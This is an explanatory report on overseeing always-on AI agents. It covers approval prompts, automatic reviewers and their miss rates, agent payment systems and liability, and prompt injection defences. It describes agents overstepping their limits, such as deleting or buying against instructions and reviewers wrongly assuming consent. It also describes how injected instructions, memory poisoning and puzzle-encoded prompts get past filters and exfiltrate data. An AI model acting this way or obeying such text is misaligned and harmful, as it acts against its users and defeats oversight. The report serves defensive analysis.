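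### Five ways to strengthen a checkpoint

The remedies differ mainly in what happens when the model loses an instruction, when the user stops reading and when the user is away. The table assumes that software outside the model applies each remedy. If the model has to remember to prepare the preview or start the timer, the remedy fails the same way Yue's rule did.

| Remedy | If the user stops reading | If the user is asleep |
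|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action outright | Still works | Still works, and the job may stall |
| Asking about several actions together | Fails, perhaps less often | The actions wait |
| Showing a preview of the result | Fails, perhaps less often | The action waits |
| Delaying the action so the user can cancel | Fails | The action goes ahead |
| Using an automatic reviewer | Works except for the reviewer's own errors | Works except for the reviewer's own errors |

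Blocking an action is the most dependable way to enforce a rule. It also reduces the number of prompts, because the agent doesn't need to ask about things it can't do. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area with no network access by default, prompts fell by 84%. The company went further with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because it believed a non-technical user shouldn't have to judge technical commands. Cowork can connect to a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. Many people would benefit from the same option for their mailbox, but Gmail's nearest permission scope, modify, still lets the agent move messages to the bin and send new ones.

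Batching replaces many small interruptions with one larger one. For example, an agent could collect the day's five email drafts and show them at 5 pm. The most relevant evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of its individual requests. People seem to think harder about a plan, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. A batch should let the user approve or refuse each item separately, because a single "Approve all" button makes it easy to approve a bad email along with four good ones. Batching doesn't work for a reply that has to go out within the hour.

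Previews have the strongest experimental support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which no single step looks wrong. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename is ordinary, so a normal approval prompt shows the user no reason to object.

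They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
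| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The large gain came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The estimated improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the log and the summary, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Half the requests in their study were unsafe, which would make people more suspicious than they would be when handling ordinary email.

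Under the earlier assumptions, a preview that raises the catch rate from 45% to 76% and doubles the cost of a prompt increases the gain per email from $1.50 to $2.44. The extra refusals of legitimate requests would reduce that gain by about 29 cents, if each wrongly refused email costs $5. Previews are therefore worthwhile for email but not for newsletters.

The preview has to come from a record of what the agent did. If the model writes the preview and has misunderstood the job, the preview will repeat the misunderstanding. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software identified 89.2% of 120 violations by tracing where each file's contents came from. Any violation the software misses will look to the user like a harmless request with a reassuring summary.

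If the user doesn't answer an approval prompt, nothing happens, but if they don't react to a countdown, the action goes ahead. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, though the study didn't test one. Gmail lets people take back a message for up to 30 seconds after they press send, which is useful when they are at the keyboard. An always-on agent's user is usually somewhere else, so a delay has to last until they are likely to look at their phone, and the cancel button has to stop the software directly. Yue had minutes to react but couldn't cancel anything from where she was.

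### How well automatic reviewers work

An automatic reviewer spares the user most approval prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's two-stage reviewer for Claude Code. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one examines only those. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user.

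The published error rates vary widely with the test. Most come from Anthropic. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the exception, a stress test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and described the task ambiguously. Yan's simulated day is a small comparison from everyday life.

| What the reviewer had to judge | Dangerous or excess actions missed | Acceptable actions flagged |
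|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what programmers wanted | 17% | Not applicable |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 18 everyday actions in Yan's study | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 |

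The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% miss rate comes from cases designed to be hard. It also includes actions that never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code lets some file changes through unchecked. Among the actions the reviewer did examine, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

Reviewers therefore find clear dangers much easier to judge than unclear permissions. Anthropic also found this when it examined dangerous actions its own reviewer had wrongly allowed. In most cases, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, when a programmer asked the agent to tidy up a piece of work, the reviewer thought this included permission to overwrite the work's history. A reviewer could similarly read too much permission into "Keep my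 inbox tidy".

In the study of paid testers, the reviewer did far better than people. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while they blocked 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. The testers therefore caught little that the software missed, but they had no special knowledge of those commands. The designer who reads an email to her own client has information about him that no reviewer has.

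If the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate held for the 100-action day, a reviewer would prevent about $17.39 in losses, slightly more than the user prevents by reading the five emails carefully, with fewer than one false alarm. Adding those five prompts would prevent another $2.72 in losses for $1.50 of attention, provided the user still caught 80% of what the reviewer missed. The rates come from coding, so this is a weak argument for using both, with the prompts limited to the emails. A reviewer that looks for destructive or unauthorised actions may not flag an email that gives a client the wrong date.

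The main objection to automatic reviewers is that users have little control over them. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer that users can barely see or adjust, like the hidden one in Claude. If a reviewer approves a bad action, the user may learn of it only from the result, without ever having seen a prompt. The company that sells the agent also builds the reviewer, decides what counts as dangerous and usually publishes the only figures on how well the reviewer works.

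The objection has become more pressing for ordinary users. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude can send email without approval if the user allows it. Claude Code users can choose another mode or add rules that the reviewer must never waive. Anthropic concedes that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully, though its evidence suggests that few people do. Even so, users should be able to see what the reviewer allowed and to name a few actions, such as sending email, that always need a person's approval.

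### What Muse's Sentinel checks

Meta built a reviewer, called the Sentinel, into Muse from the start. The Sentinel is a second agent that runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, separated from it by a system-level barrier. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary.

Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the Sentinel reaches a decision. The permissions that users can save suggest the following sequence, in which the second step is a reconstruction:

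1. Muse proposes an action, such as sending a particular reply to a buyer. Nothing has left the virtual machine yet.
2. The Sentinel compares the proposal with the permissions the user has saved.
3. If a permission covers the action, the Sentinel lets it through. If a rule forbids it, the Sentinel blocks it. If neither applies, it puts the question to the user.

This arrangement should prevent a failure like Yue's. The saved permissions don't depend on what Muse's model has in its context, so a dropped instruction wouldn't give the model new authority. The Sentinel also asks the user directly, which gives a confused or manipulated agent less chance to misdescribe its own request. Meta's announcement gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so how often the check goes wrong in practice is unknown.

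Even if Sentinel worked perfectly, it would not detect that a user had misunderstood a permission, because it only compares actions with permissions. This is an inference from the design, and Meta hasn't said it.

| | A saved permission covers the action | No saved permission covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The user would approve | The action goes ahead, as it should | The user gets an unnecessary prompt |
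| The user would refuse | The action goes ahead, and nobody is asked | The user gets a prompt and can refuse |

Robb's sale belongs in the lower left of the table if Meta is right that his standing permission covered a reply containing his address. A more accurate Sentinel wouldn't help in that case, because it would only apply the misunderstood permission more reliably.

One partial remedy would be for the agent to ask again the first time a standing permission is about to produce a new kind of consequence. A seller who had allowed all replies would get one extra prompt before a reply gave a stranger their home address, and another before a reply accepted an offer. Software can recognise a saved address in an outgoing message far more reliably than it can infer what the seller meant to allow. This would add two prompts per sale, both before the buyer set out.

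## Letting the agent spend money

An agent that buys the wrong thing usually pays with a valid card at a real shop, so neither the shop nor the bank notices anything unusual. An approval checkpoint may catch the mistake before the purchase goes through. In case it doesn't, the user needs a limit on the agent's spending and a way to get the money back.

### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy trail running shoes for less than $130. The agent finds a pair for $120, and the shop adds $11 for shipping. (These prices come from a sample order in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers whose agents pay through Stripe's Link wallet.)

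| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user sets a price limit without mentioning shipping | The agent has to guess whether $131 is too much |
| Choice of item | The agent compares shops and picks a pair | It picks the wrong size, or shoes the shop won't take back |
| Checkout | The agent fills the basket and the shop works out the total | The shop adds insurance or a paid membership |
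| Payment credential | The agent gives the shop a card number or a token | The credential also allows a larger charge, or a second one |
| Confirmation | The shop accepts the order and emails a receipt | The agent tidies the receipt away before the user sees it |
| Dispute | The user asks the shop, the card issuer or the agent's maker for a refund | Each company has a record of only part of what happened |

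The best time to ask for approval is between checkout and payment, when the user can see the total and back out without being charged. Some shops reveal shipping or tax only after they have card details. An agent using Link can then ask to raise the approved amount, but the user has to approve the new total.

Payment companies can check the amount and the seller, but they can't tell whether an agent ordered shoes in the user's size. GeekRadar points out that the correct price for the wrong size is "a perfectly plausible total". Mistakes in choosing the item therefore tend to get through even when every later step works.

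### Four ways to pay

A user can let an agent pay with a stored card, a one-time card number, a wallet with spending caps or a signed payment mandate (a record of what the user authorised). The methods differ in what they limit.

| Method | What limits the amount | Can the shop charge again? | Does anything check the item? | Can the agent buy while the user is away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The credit limit or bank balance | Yes | No | Yes |
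| One-time card number | The approved amount | No | Only the user, when approving | Only if the user has already approved |
| Capped wallet | The caps | Until the caps run out | No | Yes |
| Signed mandate | The amount or budget the user signed | Not without new authority | Yes, if software can test the condition | Yes, within the signed conditions |

Companies often advertise that their agents never see the user's card details. This protects against theft of the card number, but an agent can still misspend money with a card it can't see. The limits in the second column are more important for guarding against the agent's own mistakes.

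Link combines several of these methods. It creates a one-time number for every purchase, and customers can either approve each amount or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". Its software also tracks limits per purchase, per day and per 30 days, although Stripe notes that any of these can be unlimited. These caps are enforced rules, unlike "Don't spend more than $200" typed into a chat, which is an instructed rule that the model can later fail to follow.

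### How Muse pays

Muse pays through Link, and the user approves the total of each purchase in the chat. Stripe says more than a million businesses accept Link directly. For other shops, Link gives Muse a one-time card number limited to the approved purchase. On some sites, Muse can also use Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Because Meta requires separate approval for every purchase, the "Allow Always" choice that caught Robb out shouldn't apply to purchases.

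Stripe's guide describes how Link handles payments for agents in general. The agent sends a spend request with the amount and a description of the purchase. The request expires if the customer doesn't respond within 30 minutes. If they approve it, Link releases the one-time number, which in Stripe's example expires about twelve hours after the request. If the shop tries to charge more than the approved amount, the agent must make a new request.

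With a 30-minute window, a sleeping user may miss a bargain that the agent finds at 3 am.

The description is less reliable than the amount because the agent writes it. Stripe requires at least 100 characters explaining what the agent is buying and why, and the agent can add an itemised list. The agent also supplies the seller's name and web address for a one-time card number, while Link identifies the seller for its other payment credentials. If the agent mistakenly puts size 8 shoes in the basket and believes it chose size 9, it may tell the user they are size 9. For anything hard to return, it's worth checking the basket in Muse's browser.

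Muse was also the first agent to come with Link's purchase protections. Meta lists free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and no-fee returns, plus a return guarantee on eligible purchases. If the agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the user can return them for free without anyone having to decide who was at fault. Users should check which purchases are eligible before relying on these protections, particularly for tickets and travel, which sellers often refuse to refund.

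### How ChatGPT Wallet compares

OpenAI launched a rival, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November. It is available first to Pro subscribers in the United States, through dots. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, total and chosen card, then approve with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number that keeps the real one from the shop and the agent.

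OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Link already hid card details, so the security check is the main difference. A face or fingerprint scan is better evidence that the account's owner approved the order than a tap in a chat. It should also stop an agent that controls a browser from approving its own purchases, but the owner can still approve an order without reading it.

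OpenAI says users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. Link's free returns are probably more useful to someone whose agent bought the wrong size, since the shop isn't at fault. ChatGPT Wallet is stronger when the dispute is over whether the user approved the order.

Neither arrangement lets the agent buy while the user is away, but this is likely to change. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases. Spending limits and pre-approved purchases are planned but have no date, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Visa told Fortune (2026) that it expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first. Once users stop approving each order, they will have to rely on conditions set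 beforehand to control what the agent buys.

### What a payment mandate proves

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common way to show what a user authorised an agent to buy. The first version focused on purchases made with the user present. The current version, 0.2, also covers purchases made when the user is absent. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, where development continues.

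AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker because it runs on a language model. Users therefore approve purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code. Shops and payment companies must also use ordinary code to check what the agent sends them.

The shop checks a checkout mandate, which shows that the agent may buy a particular basket. The wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor check a payment mandate, which shows that the agent may pay for it. Each mandate carries a digital signature, which shows who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Each also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the order that the shop signed. If the order changes, the code no longer matches, so an agent can't use approval for one basket to buy another.

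A mandate can be "closed", covering one finished order, or "open", setting conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet.

| Situation | Who signs | What the mandates prove |
|---|---|---|
| The user is present | The user signs closed mandates | The user approved this basket and this payment |
| The user is about to leave | The user signs open mandates | The user approved these conditions, such as a budget |
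| The user is away | The agent signs closed mandates | The agent chose this order under those conditions |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The purchase would work like this:

1. The agent tells the user what it thinks it should buy and turns the request into conditions.
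2. The user reads the conditions on the trusted surface and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The resulting open mandates name the agent's own digital key, so another program can't use them.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.
5. The wallet and the seller compare the order with the conditions and refuse it if any condition fails. The seller can also make the user come back and confirm.

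The $1,000 limit is easy to enforce because software can compare two numbers. "Close to the main stage" is harder because AP2 requires an exact test for every type of condition, so somebody would have to list the acceptable seats. Without that list, the seating preference is only an instruction to the agent, which could buy two seats at the back for $990 with valid mandates.

A mandate therefore proves that the user approved certain conditions, but not that those conditions captured what the user wanted, since the agent drafts them and AP2 lets the agent's maker decide how. AP2 also permits the maker to sign for the user, which makes the mandate weaker evidence. It then shows only that the maker vouched that the user approved, which is little help to a user in a dispute with the maker.

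AP2 forbids an agent to reuse open mandates unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't use one approval to pay for several orders. But the protocol also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful wallet would keep its own record and refuse repeats.

### When an old permission outlasts the instruction

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (August 2026) described a gap that can exist even when every system works correctly. For example, a user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but not buy anything, and the agent orders a shirt anyway.

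Weeks earlier, the user had connected the shop and approved an access token that allows checkout. The token is still valid, so the shop accepts the order. The shop never sees the instruction not to buy, which only the agent's maker has on record. When the user complains, the shop can show an order from the right account, the maker can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

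The shirt example is hypothetical, but the weakness is real. Yue had the same problem when her token allowed deletion but her instruction forbade it. Unlike in her case, a purchase involves companies that can't see each other's records.

Luitel proposes giving each task a signed rule that other companies can check. For the shirt, the rule would allow 15 minutes of searching but no purchase. The shop would check the rule at checkout and refuse the order, even though the token permits buying.

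AP2 already does part of this. A shop that follows it must receive a checkout mandate before completing an order, and a user who asked only for a search would have no reason to sign one. An old token wouldn't be enough to complete the order, but an old mandate could be. Suppose the user signed an open mandate on Monday for any shirt under $30, then on Tuesday told the agent just to look. If the agent ordered such a shirt anyway, the order would meet the conditions of Monday's mandate, provided it hadn't expired or been used. Version 0.2 lets the agent select which mandate applies, and it recommends the shortest workable expiry without setting a maximum.

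Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Luitel. Version 0.2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates, how customers can retrieve them or how to use them to settle a dispute. AP2 can't help at a shop that doesn't use it.

Muse and ChatGPT Wallet instead close the gap by prompting the user for approval before each payment. This protects the shirt buyer as long as the maker's software always shows the prompt. If the agent pays outside the wallet, for example with a card saved in the user's account at the shop, the shop has no separate way to tell whether the user agreed.

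### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Warnings about agents' spending are much easier to find than reported losses. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said such systems could "even deplete bank accounts", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*. There seems to be no public figure for what consumers have lost through their own agents' mistakes, and Mills's report on agents inside bank accounts gave none either. The lack of reported losses is only mildly reassuring, because Muse and ChatGPT Wallet are months old, both ask before paying, and a customer who returns unwanted shoes may never report the mistake.

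In the United States, a customer's protection depends on the kind of card. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. According to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to shops, a customer who reports the problem within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later loses up to $500. If the customer waits more than 60 days after the statement, there is no limit on losses from later transfers.

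The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, counts payments made with stolen or fraudulently obtained login details as unauthorised. But under its official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who gives a relative their card is liable if the relative spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the relative may no longer use the card.

Nobody has settled whether the law treats an AI agent like the relative. Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes a transfer is authorised once the customer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Lande warned banks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that agents' purchases could "dramatically increase" their liability, which suggests that some of those purchases might count as unauthorised. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule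 or guidance on the question by November.

Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail in a claim against a bank, because the customer chose the agent and connected the account. Keeping the shoes would also weaken the customer's case by making it hard to claim that they got no benefit from the purchase.

Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is authorised if the person paying had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Credit card customers can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the shop then bears the loss. A credit card is therefore usually safer to connect to an agent than a debit card is.

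According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for "any actions taken by an Agentic Payment Provider", the company whose agent makes the payment. The rules also require the agent to use only criteria the cardholder has set, and instructions to have an expiry date. If an agent ignored a $130 limit, it would break Visa's rules and Visa could disqualify its provider, but the cardholder would still be responsible for the purchase.

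The rules create no new dispute procedure, so existing rights to dispute a charge remain. Global News reported that Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, has said disputes might change if the customer and the shop both acted correctly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", a description that fits an agent's mistake well.

The customer may also have a claim against the agent's maker, but this is where the law is least certain. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger never said that the connection had to be possible, because a human travel agent would have known. Whether the agent exceeded its authority would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. The table gives the most likely results under current US rules,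 though courts and regulators have not yet tested several of them.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card details | Mostly the bank or card issuer, if the customer reports it in time |
| The shop sent defective goods | The shop, after a successful dispute |
| The agent chose the wrong size within its instructions | The user, unless the shop or wallet offers a return |
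| The agent overspent on a debit card | Probably the user, who may have a claim against the maker |
| The agent overspent on a credit card | Unsettled between the user and the shop, with a possible claim against the maker |

New US rules don't look imminent. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 25 September that this wasn't the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame.

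In the UK, a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the payment company. The company usually bears the loss on an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A British customer may therefore be better protected than an American debit card user when a purchase falls outside their consent. It is unsettled whether an agent's mistake does.

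In a consultation on payment rules, the UK government said the rules predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. It asked whether the provisions on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

The European Commission proposed more specific rules on 11 November as part of its Digital Fairness Act. As Chargeflow describes them, the maker of a shopping agent would have to let the consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. If a shop pays the maker for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm purchases. Consumers would keep their normal rights even if they let the agent buy without confirmation.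 The proposal doesn't cover financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so it wouldn't fully settle who pays for a mistake. If the European Parliament and member states agree to it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Setting a limit that holds

Since getting money back is uncertain, it is better to limit the loss beforehand. Suppose a user lets an agent restock household supplies for a month without asking, with a limit of $50 per purchase. The agent could still spend $500 a day by making ten purchases, and it may also be able to split a $90 order into two. Adding a $200 monthly cap would stop the spending after four $50 purchases.

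The table shows the most the agent could spend at ten purchases a day.

| Limits | In one day | In a 30-day month | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase | $500 | $15,000 | $182,500 |
| $50 per purchase and $200 a month | $200 | $200 | $2,400 |
| The same, with permission ending after one month | $200 | $200 | $200 |

The monthly cap alone isn't enough for a job that lasts a month, because it renews until the permission ends. How the wallet counts a month also matters. If the cap resets on the first, the agent could spend $200 on 31 October and another $200 on 1 November, while a rolling 30-day limit would block the second $200.

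Suppose that during the month, the agent joins a shop's delivery scheme for $15 a month to avoid an $11 shipping charge. This saves money if the agent places two orders that month. When the job ends, the agent stops buying, but the shop keeps charging for the membership. Twelve renewals cost $180, but no single charge comes near either limit.

What happens at renewal depends on how the agent paid. Charges to a stored card will continue until somebody cancels, and if the shop charges that card directly, the renewals don't count toward the wallet's caps. If the shop charges the wallet, each $15 renewal falls under the $200 cap and goes through for as long as the permission lasts. A one-time card number should block the first renewal, but a failed payment doesn't necessarily cancel the membership, and the user may still owe the money.

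Asking the user to approve each purchase helps only if the approval prompt mentions the renewals. A prompt that shows only a $15 total is accurate, but it makes the membership look cheaper than many of the supplies. The software should always require approval for recurring payments, whatever the amount, and state the full commitment: "$15 today, then $15 every month until you cancel, or $180 a year." It should do the same for free trials, because the first charge is zero and nothing counts toward a spending cap until the trial ends.

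## Handling emails and web pages that try to instruct the agent

Robb's and Yue's agents did harm while working on their users' requests, without being attacked. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction from its user. The text might be in an email, a product review, a calendar invitation or a shared file. The user may be unable to see it, as with white letters on a white page.

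### Why models can't reliably tell instructions from data

When a new email triggers a run, the software gives the model the user's request, the saved notes and the email as one long piece of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model follows instructions in whatever text reaches it and can't reliably rank them by source. Developers mark which words are the user's and train models to prioritize them. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger, but nothing in the model guarantees that it won't.

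Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending their own commands to the database separately from the visitor's text, but language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

Email is especially difficult because so much of it contains legitimate requests, such as a dentist asking a patient to confirm an appointment or a client asking for a corrected invoice. An agent that ignored every request would be of little use, so the model has to judge which ones its user would want it to carry out. An attacker can exploit this by writing a request that looks ordinary.

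### The three-part danger

Willison argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to content an attacker can control, and can send information out. An attacker can then get the agent to fetch the data and send it to them.

Connecting an agent to a mailbox usually gives it all three at once: private data, text from anyone who knows the address, and a way to send messages. A read-only token stops the agent from sending email, but it may still be able to leak data by loading an image or opening a web page, because the web address can contain the stolen text. An agent with read-only mail and a browser therefore still has all three.

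An attacker may also want the agent to delete files or buy something, which doesn't require stealing data. Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* adapts Willison's idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", which covers changing things as well as sending information out. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties unless a person supervises it. Muse has all three once its user connects a mailbox and lets it send email, so it needs supervision under Meta's own rule.

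### What standing permission adds

If an agent runs whenever a message arrives, an attacker can choose when it reads a malicious email, such as at 3 am, when the user is probably asleep. An attack on a chatbot takes effect only when the user asks about a page containing the attacker's instructions, and the user is there to see the answer. If the first email to the agent fails, the attacker can reword it and try again the next night. The attacker may learn little from a failed attempt, but can practise on their own account with the same agent.

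The user may not notice a successful attack either, because people tend to see only an agent's final response, which can look normal even when the attack has worked (Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026).

A single successful attack can persist through an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's saved notes or files loads again each time the agent starts. Meta (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once", which is convenient if the details really came from that person. But if an attacker planted a false note in November saying that the user's accountant had a new email address, it would have no effect until April, when the agent would send the user's tax return to a stranger. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of memory poisoning and prompt injection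 among the problems that model developers still have to work on.

### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make an attack less likely to work, while others make certain results impossible even if the model obeys the attacker.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing, though most attacks fail | Some legitimate requests that the model wrongly ignores |
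| Filtering content before the model reads it | Nothing, though it removes many known attacks | Speed, and some harmless messages |
| Keeping passwords and tokens from the model | The model can't reveal them | Very little |
| Restricting outgoing traffic | The agent can't contact unapproved destinations | New shops, websites or correspondents |
| Withdrawing autonomy after the agent reads untrusted content | The agent takes no risky action without the user's approval | Most unattended work on incoming mail |
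| Separating the part that reads from the part that acts | An email can't add steps to the plan | Jobs in which the next step depends on what the email asks for |

Willison is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes how an attacker can also hide instructions in a puzzle that the main model can decode but a small filter can't. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would slow down every request and cost more to run.

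According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Muse keeps its user's real credentials away from the part of the system that reads untrusted content. This barely inconveniences the user, but many attacks can succeed by getting the agent to use an account without revealing its password.

Restrictions on outgoing traffic can fail even when an agent contacts only approved addresses. Anthropic limited Claude Cowork to a list of approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported an attack that used a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry a key other than the user's.

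Email has the same problem, because the user's mail provider has to be on the approved list and will deliver to anyone. Limiting the agent to approved websites does little to stop it from emailing a thief, so the software also has to check the recipient.

Withdrawing autonomy means that once the agent has read outside content, the software requires the user's approval for any action that others can see or the user can't undo. An email agent reads outside content at the start of almost every run, so it would need approval for nearly everything it sends. It could still sort mail and write drafts overnight. The protection also depends on the user reading the approval requests carefully, which many people don't do.

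The last approach in the table comes from a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan, without reading any outside content.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns only what the plan needs, such as a date or an amount.
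3. Ordinary software labels each piece of data with its source.
4. Before each action, the software checks whether data from that source may be used in that way.

An email telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox would reach only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. But the attacker can still send false information. A fake invoice with the wrong amount looks like any other invoice to the quarantined model, and a summary can repeat the attacker's words to the user, who may act on them.

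CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' work and security, according to Tallam and Miller. It also roughly doubles the number of times the software runs a model. They estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which would annoy someone waiting for an answer but hardly matters overnight. The main drawback for an always-on agent is less flexibility, because CaMeL has to plan the work before reading the mail. That suits "add each invoice to my spreadsheet", where the plan is the same every time, but not "deal with whatever comes in", where the plan depends on the mail.

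### How often attacks succeed

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) tested four models in two settings. One was AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and shopping tasks, where a second model wrote the attacks and revised them after seeing how the agent responded. The other was a difficult set of web-research tasks with attacks planted in several places.

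| Model | AgentDojo, 1 attempt | AgentDojo, 5 attempts | Hard web research, 1 attempt | Hard web research, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 11.7% | 33.2% | 77.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 10.5% | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 30.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The web-research test had only 30 pairs of user task and attack, so its percentages are rough, but the gap between Claude and Muse Spark is far too large to be chance. Meta conceded that Muse Spark was "susceptible" to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure. It called the results a baseline for future products because Meta AI, the assistant that used the model then, had few connections to outside services.

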